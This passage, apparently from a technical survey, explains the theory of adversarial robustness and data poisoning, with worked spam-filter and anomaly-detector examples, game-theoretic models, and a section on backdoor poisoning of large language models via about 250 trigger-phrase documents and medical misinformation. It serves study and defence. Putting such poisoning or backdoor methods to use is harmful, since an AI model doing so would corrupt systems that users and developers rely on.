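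Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the result as "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". "Statistical" means that they count examples, not computing time, and "distribution-free" means that they compare how many examples robust and ordinary learning need to guarantee success on every distribution. On a particular distribution, robust learning may still need many more examples than ordinary learning.

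Robust classifiers can also be less accurate. In the one-dimensional spam example, more data brings the learner's error closer to 6.7%, the best possible under attack, but never down to the 2.3% that is possible when nobody attacks.

For some perturbation sets, robust learning is easier than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues gave the example of an attacker who can turn any input into any other. The only sensible classifiers are then "block everything" and "block nothing", and in the realizable setting a single example is enough to choose between them. This is true even if the class contains every possible classifier and so has infinite VC dimension. Finite VC dimension, though sufficient for robust learning, is therefore not necessary. A complicated measure characterises which combinations of class and perturbation sets are learnable, and Montasser's 2026 result implies that this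 measure is never more than a constant times the VC dimension. It is still unknown whether a simpler measure gives the right sample size for each combination.

The September paper also helps explain when a proper learner can succeed. In some classes, the learner can replace any vote with a single classifier from the class that agrees with the vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent. The projection number is the smallest k ≥ 2 for which this is possible. If it is finite, a proper learner needs a sample proportional to (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε.

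### Distributions on which robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described a distribution on which one example is enough for ordinary learning but not for robust learning. For example, each input might have 10,000 features that vary independently around their means with a standard deviation of 5. Each feature's mean is either +1 or −1 in one class and has the opposite sign in the other, and the learner does not know the signs.

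Suppose the learner uses a single example from the first class as the weights of a linear classifier. A new input from that class then scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier almost never errs. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average magnitude is about 4.1. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.25 in the worst direction can therefore move the score by about 10,200 and make the classifier misclassify roughly half of all inputs. If the learner averages ten examples instead, much of the noise cancels. The same attack then moves the score by only 3,800, and the classifier still almost never errs.

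Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning needs a sample size proportional to r²√p, up to a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of features and r is the size of the shift. This lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, even when the attacker uses one fixed shift for each class and never looks at the classifier.

This result is compatible with the theorems of 2026. Linear classifiers with p features have VC dimension p + 1, so the distribution-free bounds require a sample size proportional to p, with or without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues' distribution is much easier than the worst case, needing one example for ordinary learning and about √p for robust learning.

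The same paper also describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to resist small changes to every pixel. It fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but got only 47% of attacked test images right. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figure was around 90%. The paper suggests that MNIST is easier because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each pixel removes small changes. In a simplified model of such data, a classifier that rounds first needs no more data for robust learning than for ordinary learning.

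Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether bagging networks trained this way would narrow the gap between performance on training and test images. Their theorem doesn't settle the question, because adversarial training only approximates robust ERM, and the VC dimension of a modern network is typically so large that the bound would be useless for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

### When the true class can change

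*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proved that if an attacker can flip even one bit of the input, only trivial classes of classifiers, those with at most two members, can be robustly learned from a reasonable amount of data on every distribution. This sounds like the opposite of the 2026 theorems.

They counted errors against the true class of the altered input, whereas the 2026 theorems use the original label. Suppose two words always appear together in an email or not at all. One rule calls an email malicious if it contains the first word, and another if it contains the second. No sample can distinguish these rules. If an attacker removes one of the words, the rules disagree, and a learner that has to match the true rule can only guess. If errors are counted against the original label, the attacker can fool either rule by adding or removing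 the word it checks for, so both have a robust risk of 100%. If the class contains no other rules, the agnostic theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as a classifier that always fails.

Learning can also be hard under Gourdeau and colleagues' definition even when the distribution is as simple as possible. Suppose each word in the vocabulary appears in an email with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the true rule calls an email malicious if it contains all of 20 particular words. Only about one email in a million does. A sample of 10,000 emails will probably contain no malicious ones, so the learner can't tell this rule from one that requires 20 other words. But for more than half of all emails, an attacker can change at most ten words and produce an email on which the two rules disagree. In general, rules of this kind are efficiently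 learnable if and only if the number of changes the attacker can make grows no faster than the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) proves the stronger result that the sample size must grow exponentially with the number of changes. This lower bound also applies to any class that contains these rules, including linear classifiers.

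These negative results matter less in spam filtering, where the original label usually remains correct, than in applications where a permitted change can alter the object's true class.

### Computing time

A learner may have enough data to determine a robust classifier but not enough time to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable:

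- no robust classifier exists
- finding one takes too much data
- the data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation
- researchers have not yet found the right algorithm

They argued against the second explanation by proving that, under standard assumptions about the data, a robust classifier can be found from relatively few examples whenever one exists. They supported the third by constructing a task that a simple linear classifier learns quickly when nobody attacks. A moderate number of examples contains enough information to learn this task robustly, but any algorithm that uses the data only through averages needs exponentially many steps to do so. Most standard methods, including common forms of gradient descent, use the data this way. Nearest-neighbour methods are an exception, although the researchers expected the task to be hard for them too.

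*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient algorithms. The task is to distinguish truly random strings of bits from the output of a generator with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can do this quickly, and the best classifier tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs. The number of examples needed is proportional to the length of the key. However, an efficient learner without the key cannot do noticeably better than chance on every version of the task unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. Adding a feature to each input that gives away its label makes ordinary learning trivial, but robust learning stays as hard as before because the attacker can change that feature.

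Gourdeau and colleagues generalized this trick to any classification problem that is hard to learn. They write every bit of the input 2k + 1 times and add the correct label as a final bit. An ordinary learner can just read the final bit. An attacker who can flip k bits can change that bit, but not the majority among the copies of any other bit, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. The proof works whichever label counts as correct for an altered input.

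The theorems of 2026 assume that the learner can carry out robust ERM. If robust ERM is fast and d* is not too large, bagging is fast too, and its runs can be done in parallel. In the problems that Gourdeau and colleagues construct, d* is at most the number of bits in the input, so robust ERM must be the slow part. Exact binomial bagging is impractical because even 100 examples have more than 10³⁰ subsets, but Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a random selection of subsets is enough in the realizable setting. The number of subsets needed again grows with d*.

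### Unknown perturbation sets and tampered samples

Both 2026 papers assume that the learner knows N(x) for every input. A designer cannot list every message into which a spammer might turn an advertisement, and the guarantee covers only the manipulations listed. In the one-dimensional example, the best filter against spammers who can lower scores by 1 has an error of 6.7%, but its error rises to 18.8% if they can lower scores by 2.

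Montasser's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), treats unknown perturbation sets as a separate problem. One approach gives the learner a perfect attack program instead of a description of N(x). For any classifier and input, the program finds a manipulation that works or reports that there is none. Montasser's 2026 paper reduces the number of times the learner must call this program, but the new bound is proportional to the Littlestone dimension, a quantity from online learning theory that is at least as large as the VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is infinite for the simple rule "block everything above a threshold" if the threshold can be any number, so in that case the bound places no limit on the number of calls.

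Another approach allows any test input but lets the classifier decline to answer. The learner receives labelled examples from the original source and unlabelled examples of the inputs it must classify. It aims to make few errors when it answers and to rarely decline ordinary inputs. The designer no longer has to list the possible manipulations, but needs a way to handle the inputs that the classifier rejects.

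The 2026 theorems also require every training example to be drawn independently from the distribution that produces unmanipulated future inputs. The agnostic theorem allows wrong labels only if they are part of that distribution. If an attacker plants examples in the training data, the sample no longer comes from the distribution on which the designer needs low risk, and robust ERM fits the planted examples as closely as the genuine ones.

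## Learning from training data that an attacker has corrupted

A spam filter that retrains on incoming mail learns partly from messages that spammers wrote. The damage they can do this way depends mainly on their share of the training data.

### The limit for any learner

Valiant introduced a model of this problem, called malicious noise, a year after he introduced PAC learning. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − η; otherwise, the attacker chooses both the input and its label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li gave this attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε).

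A simplified version of their proof uses only two filters. Suppose that identical copies of one newsletter make up 10% of genuine mail. Filter A blocks the newsletter, filter B delivers it, and they agree on everything else. The learner knows that one of the filters is right. It has 1,100 training emails, 100 of them from the attacker.

1. If A is right, the 1,000 genuine emails include about 100 copies of the newsletter labelled malicious. The attacker adds 100 copies labelled legitimate.
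2. If B is right, the genuine copies are labelled legitimate, and the attacker adds 100 labelled malicious.
3. The training data look the same in both cases. Whatever the learner decides about the newsletter, it is wrong in one of them, and its error is then 10%.

The attacker needed 100 emails out of 1,100, or 9.1%. In general, there must be as many planted copies as genuine ones, so to force an error of ε the attacker needs a share η of the training data such that η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). An attacker with a larger share can use the surplus for genuine examples. More training data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. A share of η can therefore force an error of η/(1 − η), which is 1.0% for a share of 1%, 5.3% for 5% and 25% for 20%.

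The theorem covers almost every class of classifiers. It requires only two classifiers in the class and four inputs, one for each possible combination of the two classifiers' labels.

Kearns and Li also proved that learning from a finite set of candidate classifiers can succeed when the attacker's share is below ε/4. Any candidate that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of a large enough sample then has an error below ε. With a thousand candidates, ε = 10% and δ = 1%, their proof requires about 2,930 examples of each class. Without an attacker, the classical formula requires 115 in total.

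The learner needs many more examples as the attacker's share of the training data approaches the limit of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the error rate the learner is allowed. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that if the share is Δ below this limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. For ε = 10% and d = 10, that is about 2,000 examples when the share is one percentage point below the limit and 110,000 when it is a tenth of a point below, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

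A designer can use the limit to rule out unachievable specifications. If outsiders supply a tenth of the training data, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 5% without some further assumption about the attacker or the data.

### Attackers who choose what to corrupt

Under malicious noise, the genuine examples that the attacker replaces are chosen at random. In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the attacker see the whole genuine sample before replacing a share η of it with anything. No learner can then guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class, but any class with finite VC dimension can be learned to any error above 2η.

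The factor of two arises because each changed label removes true evidence and adds false evidence. In the newsletter example, 100 of 1,000 genuine emails are copies of the newsletter. An attacker who can alter only 50 emails, or 5%, changes the labels on half of these copies. The sample then contains 50 copies with each label, whichever filter is right, so the learner again risks an error of 10%.

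All these limits assume that the classifier gives a fixed answer to each input. If it instead labels each copy of the newsletter by tossing a coin, its error is 5% whichever filter is right. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that randomness can at best halve the limit for malicious noise, but their learner needed a sample larger than the number of possible inputs to do so. With a reasonable amount of data, it reached only six-sevenths of the limit. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) reached half the limit with a sample proportional to d/ε², and settled the corresponding questions for nasty noise.

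| Attacker with a share η | Lowest error, fixed answers | Lowest error, random answers | Both for η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies examples at random places (malicious noise) | η/(1 − η) | ½ η/(1 − η) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Replaces chosen examples (nasty noise) | 2η | 1.5η | 10% and 7.5% |
| Changes the labels of chosen examples | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

For nasty noise, the 1.5η falls to η if the learner also has a large unlabelled sample that nobody has tampered with. Companies often have plenty of unlabelled data, though they would have to be sure where it came from.

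Random answers are less attractive in security than they appear in the table, because a spammer can resend a message until the classifier happens to accept it. But Blanc also shows that if no single input is frequent, a designer can make the random choices in advance, one for each possible input, and get a fixed classifier with about the same error. The higher limits therefore come only from inputs that recur often in identical form, and a person could check the labels of those few by hand.

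The choice between the two models matters more when computing time is limited. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise on every distribution, another efficient algorithm can learn under nasty noise at the same rate. Blanc later reported that the conversion raises the error by at most about η, and that no conversion can do better in general.

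When the algorithm only has to work on one known distribution, however, nasty noise can be much harder to handle than malicious noise. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are classes that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm gets even 51% of answers right with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The proof works for any factor in place of a hundred. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning pairs with the same input and opposite labels. Other algorithms can exploit such pairs, because at least one example in each pair must come from the attacker.

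Malicious noise is the better model of spammers, because they can add mail to the training data but cannot delete anyone else's. The resentful labellers in the survey by Grosse and colleagues could alter the labels of examples they chose, so a company that worries about its own staff should plan for an error of 2η.

### A detector that retrains itself

The limits described so far apply to the best possible learner. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked how much work it takes to mislead one particular learner, a simple anomaly detector. The detector places a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data and raises an alarm for any point outside. It retrains periodically, adding every new point it has accepted as normal. The attacker wants it to accept a particular intrusion D radii outside the sphere.

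The best place for a planted point is on the surface of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion. The detector still accepts a point there, and no other accepted point pulls the mean further in that direction. Suppose the training set grows from n₀ = N genuine points to n₁, n₂ and so on, as the attacker adds points before each retraining. In round i, the new points are a fraction 1 − nᵢ₋₁/nᵢ of the whole set and lie one radius from the old mean. The mean therefore moves by that fraction of a radius, and after T rounds it has moved by

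D = (1 − n₀/n₁) + (1 − n₁/n₂) + … + (1 − n_{T−1}/n_T)

The attacker must balance early progress against later progress, because every planted point makes the mean harder to move. For a given total number of points, the product of the ratios between successive training set sizes is fixed, and their sum is smallest when they are all equal. The training set should therefore grow by the same factor in every round.

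If N = 1,000 and D = 2, an attacker with four rounds has to double the training set each time, adding 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 points, or 15,000 in total. With ten rounds, about 8,300 points are enough. A single round can never move the mean by a full radius, however many points the attacker adds.

If time is no object, the attacker should add one point per round. The shifts are then 1/(N + 1), 1/(N + 2) and so on, and after M points their sum is at most ln(1 + M/N). Solving for M gives the bound on the attacker's effort:

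M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

For N = 1,000 and D = 2 this is about 6,400 points. The effort grows exponentially with distance, which sounds reassuring.

The calculation is this simple because it assumes that the attacker supplies every new point, knows the detector's current state and can place points exactly on the surface. These assumptions favour the attacker, but the calculation also assumes that the detector never discards old data, which favours the defender. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, pointed out that keeping all old data defeats the purpose of retraining, because the detector adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change.

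A detector that keeps only n points must drop one whenever a new one arrives. If it drops points at random, each planted point moves the mean by 1/n of a radius on average, so the attacker needs only nD points to move it D radii. Dropping the oldest point lets the attacker progress at essentially the same rate. In simulations, the attacker's progress was still linear when the detector dropped the point nearest to the new one, a rule that had seemed more promising because it preserves variety in the data. Progress under this rule became faster as the number of features grew.

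Kloft and Laskov then limited the attacker to a share ν of the traffic. When the mean has moved by D, planted points push it outwards by ν/n per step on average, while genuine points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. The expression has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit, because in both cases planted data have to outweigh genuine data. An attacker who needs a displacement D must control a share of at least D/(1 + D).

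| Distance to the intrusion, in radii | Points needed if 1,000 genuine points stay forever | Points needed with a window of 1,000 | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 221 | 200 | 17% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

The last column assumes that the detector always accepts genuine points. In reality, some fall outside the sphere as it moves and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard that restores an earlier state and pauses learning if the false alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The displacement is then at most (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 in the simpler model.

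They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack from a standard penetration-testing toolkit. The attacks were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. At such distances the exponential bound gives almost no protection, since with N = 1,000 it is only 60 to 196 points. In experiments with a window of 250 requests, an attacker in full control had to overwrite at most 35% of them.

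The limit on the attacker's share of traffic was more useful. Across the 20 attacks, the share needed to succeed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of the attack that needed the largest share, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. An attacker would have to send a great many requests to supply 15% of a busy site's traffic, but might need very few on a quiet site. Kloft and Laskov did not consider this limit sufficient protection by itself.

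### Poisoning a spam filter

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines these scores to label each message spam, legitimate or unsure. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes under two restrictions. The attacker could not choose the headers of the attack messages, and the filter's owner always labelled those messages correctly as spam.

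The dictionary attack works even when every training message is correctly labeled. It extends the trick of mixing ordinary words into spam by putting an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words in every message. Suppose that out of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, "agenda" occurs in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Its spam score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.05 before a small correction for rare words. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages, the score is 0.83. A word that occurs in 100 legitimate messages and five spam messages rises only from 0.05 to 0.51, so the attack most affects the scores of the rarer words that distinguish one person's mail from another's.

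Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages made the filter useless. A list of the 90,000 most common words from internet discussion groups worked better than the dictionary because it included slang and misspellings. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues reported detailed figures for training sets of about 1,000 messages, 1% of them controlled by the attacker.

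| Attack | Legitimate mail delivered | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Discussion-group words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The focused attack tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam that contains them. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training data and guessed 30% of the words, only 30% of the targeted messages still reached the inbox. When the attacker guessed half the words, 5.8% did. Removing training messages that lowered the filter's accuracy stopped every dictionary attack, but most focused attacks still succeeded.

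In the theory of malicious noise, a learner can limit its loss of accuracy to about 1% when an attacker controls 1% of the training examples, provided that it has enough data and one of the rules it can choose from is perfect. With 1% of its training data corrupted, SpamBayes lost a third or more of legitimate mail. The theoretical limit applies to the best possible learner, and a filter that adds up separate word scores, such as SpamBayes, can do far worse.

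The 1% figure also understates the attacker's effort, because the attack messages are very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that when attack messages made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the others combined. A designer who limits the attacker's share has to decide what to count, and for this filter a limit on words per message would have been more relevant than a limit on the number of messages.

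### One bad example in a hundred

An attack can also work with a single example of normal size. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked classifiers that place the boundary where the gap between the classes is widest. Only the training examples near or beyond the edge of the gap affect the boundary's position, so one well-placed example can move it a long way.

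Their attack copies a genuine example and gives the copy the wrong label. It then changes the copy's features step by step in whichever direction most increases the retrained classifier's errors on a separate set of examples. For handwritten digits, the result was a blurred image that looked partly like the digit named on its false label. With 100 training images, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Random label changes did much less damage.

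These were illustrative runs on a very small training set. The follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), kept the best of five attempts. In a further experiment, the attacker needed at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the same error. Even so, random label errors are clearly a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker can do with the same number of examples.

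### Why the breakdown point is not enough

Statisticians had studied estimates from corrupted data long before the first poisoning attacks on spam filters. Their best-known measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The mean has a breakdown point of practically zero, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it anywhere, while the median has a breakdown point of one half. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues named robust statistics as a foundation for defences against poisoning, and replacing the mean with the median is an obvious first step.

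With many features, however, an estimate can be useless long before it breaks down. Suppose an attacker supplies 10% of the examples of one class, with extremely high values for every feature. If each feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1, each median moves by only 0.14. But with 10,000 features, the estimated centre of the class moves by 0.14 × √10,000 = 14 standard deviations.

The example by Tsipras and colleagues has 10,000 weak features, with means of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Without an attack, a classifier that assigns inputs to the nearer class centre, estimated by the median of each feature, almost never errs. If the attacker corrupts 10% of the second class's training data, each of its medians moves from −0.03 to about +0.11. Inputs from both classes are then nearer to the first centre, so the classifier misclassifies practically the whole second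 class, even though the medians have a breakdown point of 50%.

In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, and independently Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, found efficient estimators whose error grows little or not at all with the number of features. These estimators look for directions in which the data vary suspiciously, rather than treating each feature separately. They require assumptions about the genuine data that a designer often cannot justify, for example that it is normally distributed.

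Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that the damage an attacker can do depends on the data set. They calculated approximate upper limits on this damage when outliers are removed before training. Two image data sets were resilient, but adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23%.

### Attacks on a single input

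Most of the guarantees above limit the average error, but an attacker may want only one particular message to get through and can corrupt the training data with that message in mind. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* that learning is still possible if the number of corrupted examples grows more slowly than the sample. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if the attacker controls a fixed share η of the examples and some classifier in the class is perfect, the achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is again the VC dimension.

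The factor d arises because the attacker can choose which evidence to corrupt after learning the target. Suppose there are 20 newsletters, each making up 1% of genuine mail, and the class contains a filter for every way of labelling them. An attacker who controls 1% of the training data can cancel the evidence about one newsletter. If the attacker has to choose before knowing which newsletter matters, only 1% of mail is at risk. If the attacker knows which one matters, they can cancel the evidence about any of the 20, so 20% of mail is at risk.

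A learner can limit the damage by splitting its data into groups, training one classifier on each, and letting them vote. Each corrupted example affects at most one group. If there are three times as many groups as corrupted examples, at least two-thirds of the classifiers are trained on clean data, and the vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least a sixth of the classifiers would have erred without any attack. Such inputs are rare if each group is large enough to train an accurate classifier.

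Levine and Feizi (2021) turned voting into a practical defence for neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which gives a certificate for each answer. If 150 of 250 classifiers vote for "legitimate" and 100 for "malicious", an attacker would have to change 25 votes to produce a tie, so adding 24 training examples cannot alter the answer. The certificate holds regardless of the data distribution or how the attacker chose the examples.

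The guarantees are modest for difficult data. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they covered at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted images. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, they covered at least half against nine planted images in a training set of 50,000. Smaller groups would tolerate more planted images, but each classifier would have less data to learn from.

### Large language models

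Developers train large language models on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. For years researchers measured poisoning as a share of the training data, and even a small share of such a large collection is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

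This is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns errors on genuine data. A trigger phrase that never occurs in genuine text adds nothing to that error. Because genuine text has no examples of the phrase to counteract the planted ones, adding clean data does not weaken their effect. The damage comes when the attacker types the phrase. The attacker has then changed both the training data and the data the system receives in use, so a guarantee about future genuine data does not cover the result.

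Ordinary tests may miss poisoning even when the attack uses no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

### Choosing a bound

Kloft and Laskov's bound is the most useful of these to system operators because they can enforce both of its conditions. A website can cap the share of training data it accepts from any one source and stop learning when false alarms increase. But the bound covers only one simple detector, and an attacker who controls many sources can get around the cap.

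The limits for malicious and nasty noise apply to every learner, but they can only show that a goal is out of reach. A particular filter may do far worse than these limits, as SpamBayes did. The theory of targeted poisoning is discouraging for classifiers with many features. A linear filter with 10,000 features has a VC dimension of 10,001, so the product dη reaches 100% when the attacker controls one training example in 10,000. That is the worst case over all distributions. The risk for real mail may be much lower, but a designer cannot use the theorem to find out. A voting certificate gives a numerical guarantee for each message, and it is the only one of these guarantees that a designer can compute for a neural network without knowing the distribution.

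Every bound except the certificates requires an estimate of the attacker's share. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the share of training data from public sources was usually either large or zero. When none of the data is public, the main remaining risk comes from insiders and suppliers. Most of these bounds guarantee very little when the public share is large, until the designer reduces that share.

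## Games in which classifier and attacker respond to each other

A perturbation set allows some manipulations without penalty and rules out all others. Real spammers make trade-offs, and misspell a product's name only if the filter would otherwise block the message. Their messages therefore depend on the filter, and a designer who can predict their choices may do better than one who prepares for every allowed manipulation.

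Suppose the one-dimensional filter blocks every score above 0, and lowering a score by 1 costs a spammer exactly what a delivered message is worth. Spammers leave messages below 0 alone because the filter already delivers them, and messages above 1 because disguising them costs more than delivery is worth. They move the remaining 13.6% of spam to just below 0. A filter that also blocks a very narrow band just below 0 catches all of the moved spam and blocks almost no additional legitimate mail, so its error is about 2.3%, compared with 6.7% for the best threshold against arbitrary shifts of up to 1. But once spammers find out about the band, they move their messages to just below it, and the error rises to 9.1%.

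The games that Barreno and colleagues defined in 2010 describe such exchanges, but working out how each side should play requires specific costs.

### One exchange between spammer and filter

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues assigned explicit gains and losses to both sides. The classifier gains or loses a set amount for each combination of true and predicted class, and loses some for each feature it measures. The attacker gains when a malicious input is classified as innocent, and loses some for each feature it changes. The attacker changes only malicious inputs.

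The exchange starts with a naive Bayes filter, which treats the words in an email as independent within each class. Its score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is malicious, and each word raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. In the word filter from the earlier example, the weights are 1.5 for "cheap", 1.2 for "pills", 0.8 for "click", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "agenda", and the threshold is 1. A message with the first three words scores 3.5, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least 2.5.

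Suppose it costs 1 to insert a word, 2 to misspell "click", and 4 to misspell "cheap" or "pills". Inserting "meeting" and "agenda" costs 2 and lowers the score by 3, and no lower-cost change is enough to get the message past the filter. The spammer therefore inserts the two words if delivery is worth more than 2, and otherwise sends the message unaltered. A spammer limited only by the number of changes would instead insert "meeting" and misspell "cheap", which costs 5.

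Finding the lowest-cost combination of changes among thousands of words is a form of the knapsack problem, which has no known algorithm that is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues round the scores and build a table of the lowest-cost way to achieve each reduction, considering one more word at each step. The work grows in proportion to the reduction needed and the number of possible changes.

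The classifier then replies. Of all the quantities in Bayes' formula that it has to estimate, the spammer has changed only p(x | M). For a received message x′, the filter replaces it with

p_A(x′ | M) = sum of p(x | M) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 20% of legitimate mail and 3.3% of spam, and "agenda" in 10% and 3.9%. These rates match the weights above. In undisguised spam, the original message is about 720 times as common as the same message with the two words added. When the filter adds the original message's probability to the sum, the disguised message's score rises from 0.5 to about 7.1, and the filter blocks it.

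The same reasoning can keep legitimate mail from being classified as spam. If a message looks like spam but a spammer could easily have disguised it, it is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced. In one version of the test, adding a character lost the spammer 0.1 points. The table shows how much spam got through when blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as delivering spam.

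| Attack | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes also blocked two legitimate messages. The new filter blocked one under the synonym attack and none under the others.

These tests favour the filter, because the simulated spammer has exactly the costs the filter assumes and acts as if the filter were still plain naive Bayes. A spammer who expected the filter to respond would choose a different disguise.

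Dalvi and colleagues analysed only one move by each side because the full game is too large. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, a number with 309 digits. They proved that if every change either has the same cost or is impossible, a stable pair of strategies exists and a computer can find it in reasonable time. Even then, both sides would need to know the probability of every possible message.

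They did simulate repeated play, in which the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the filter's decisions after each round. In the version with added words, spammers added the words that looked most innocent, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and spammers switched to others. The abandoned words then looked innocent again, so spammers returned to them, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two values.

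### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A small game has the same kind of cycle. The filter can look only for known spam words (narrow) or also catch disguised ones (broad), which blocks more legitimate mail. The spammer can send plain or disguised messages. Each cell gives the filter's payoff, then the spammer's.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Broad filter | 3, 0 | 2, −1 |

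A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. No cell in this table qualifies, because the spammer prefers disguised messages against a narrow filter and plain messages against a broad one, while the designer prefers a broad filter against disguised messages and a narrow one against plain messages. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The designer chooses the broad filter with probability 2/3, the spammer disguises half of all messages, and the filter's average payoff is 2.5.

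In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice first and the other responds to it. If the designer commits to the broad filter, the spammer sends plain messages and the designer gets 3, compared with 1 for committing to the narrow filter. The best commitment, together with the spammer's response, is the Stackelberg equilibrium. In this example, the designer does better by announcing the choice than by keeping it secret.

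A designer who assumes that the spammer wants to do as much harm as possible would also pick the broad filter, but would expect only 2. This worst-case calculation is too pessimistic, because the spammer has no reason to send disguised messages that the filter will block.

### When a spam filter has a unique equilibrium

In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied the case in which both sides move at once. They thought the Stackelberg model usually gives the attacker too much information, since email providers do not publish their current security measures. But when both sides move at once and the game has several Nash equilibria, each side may play its part of a different one, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that guarantee exactly one equilibrium.

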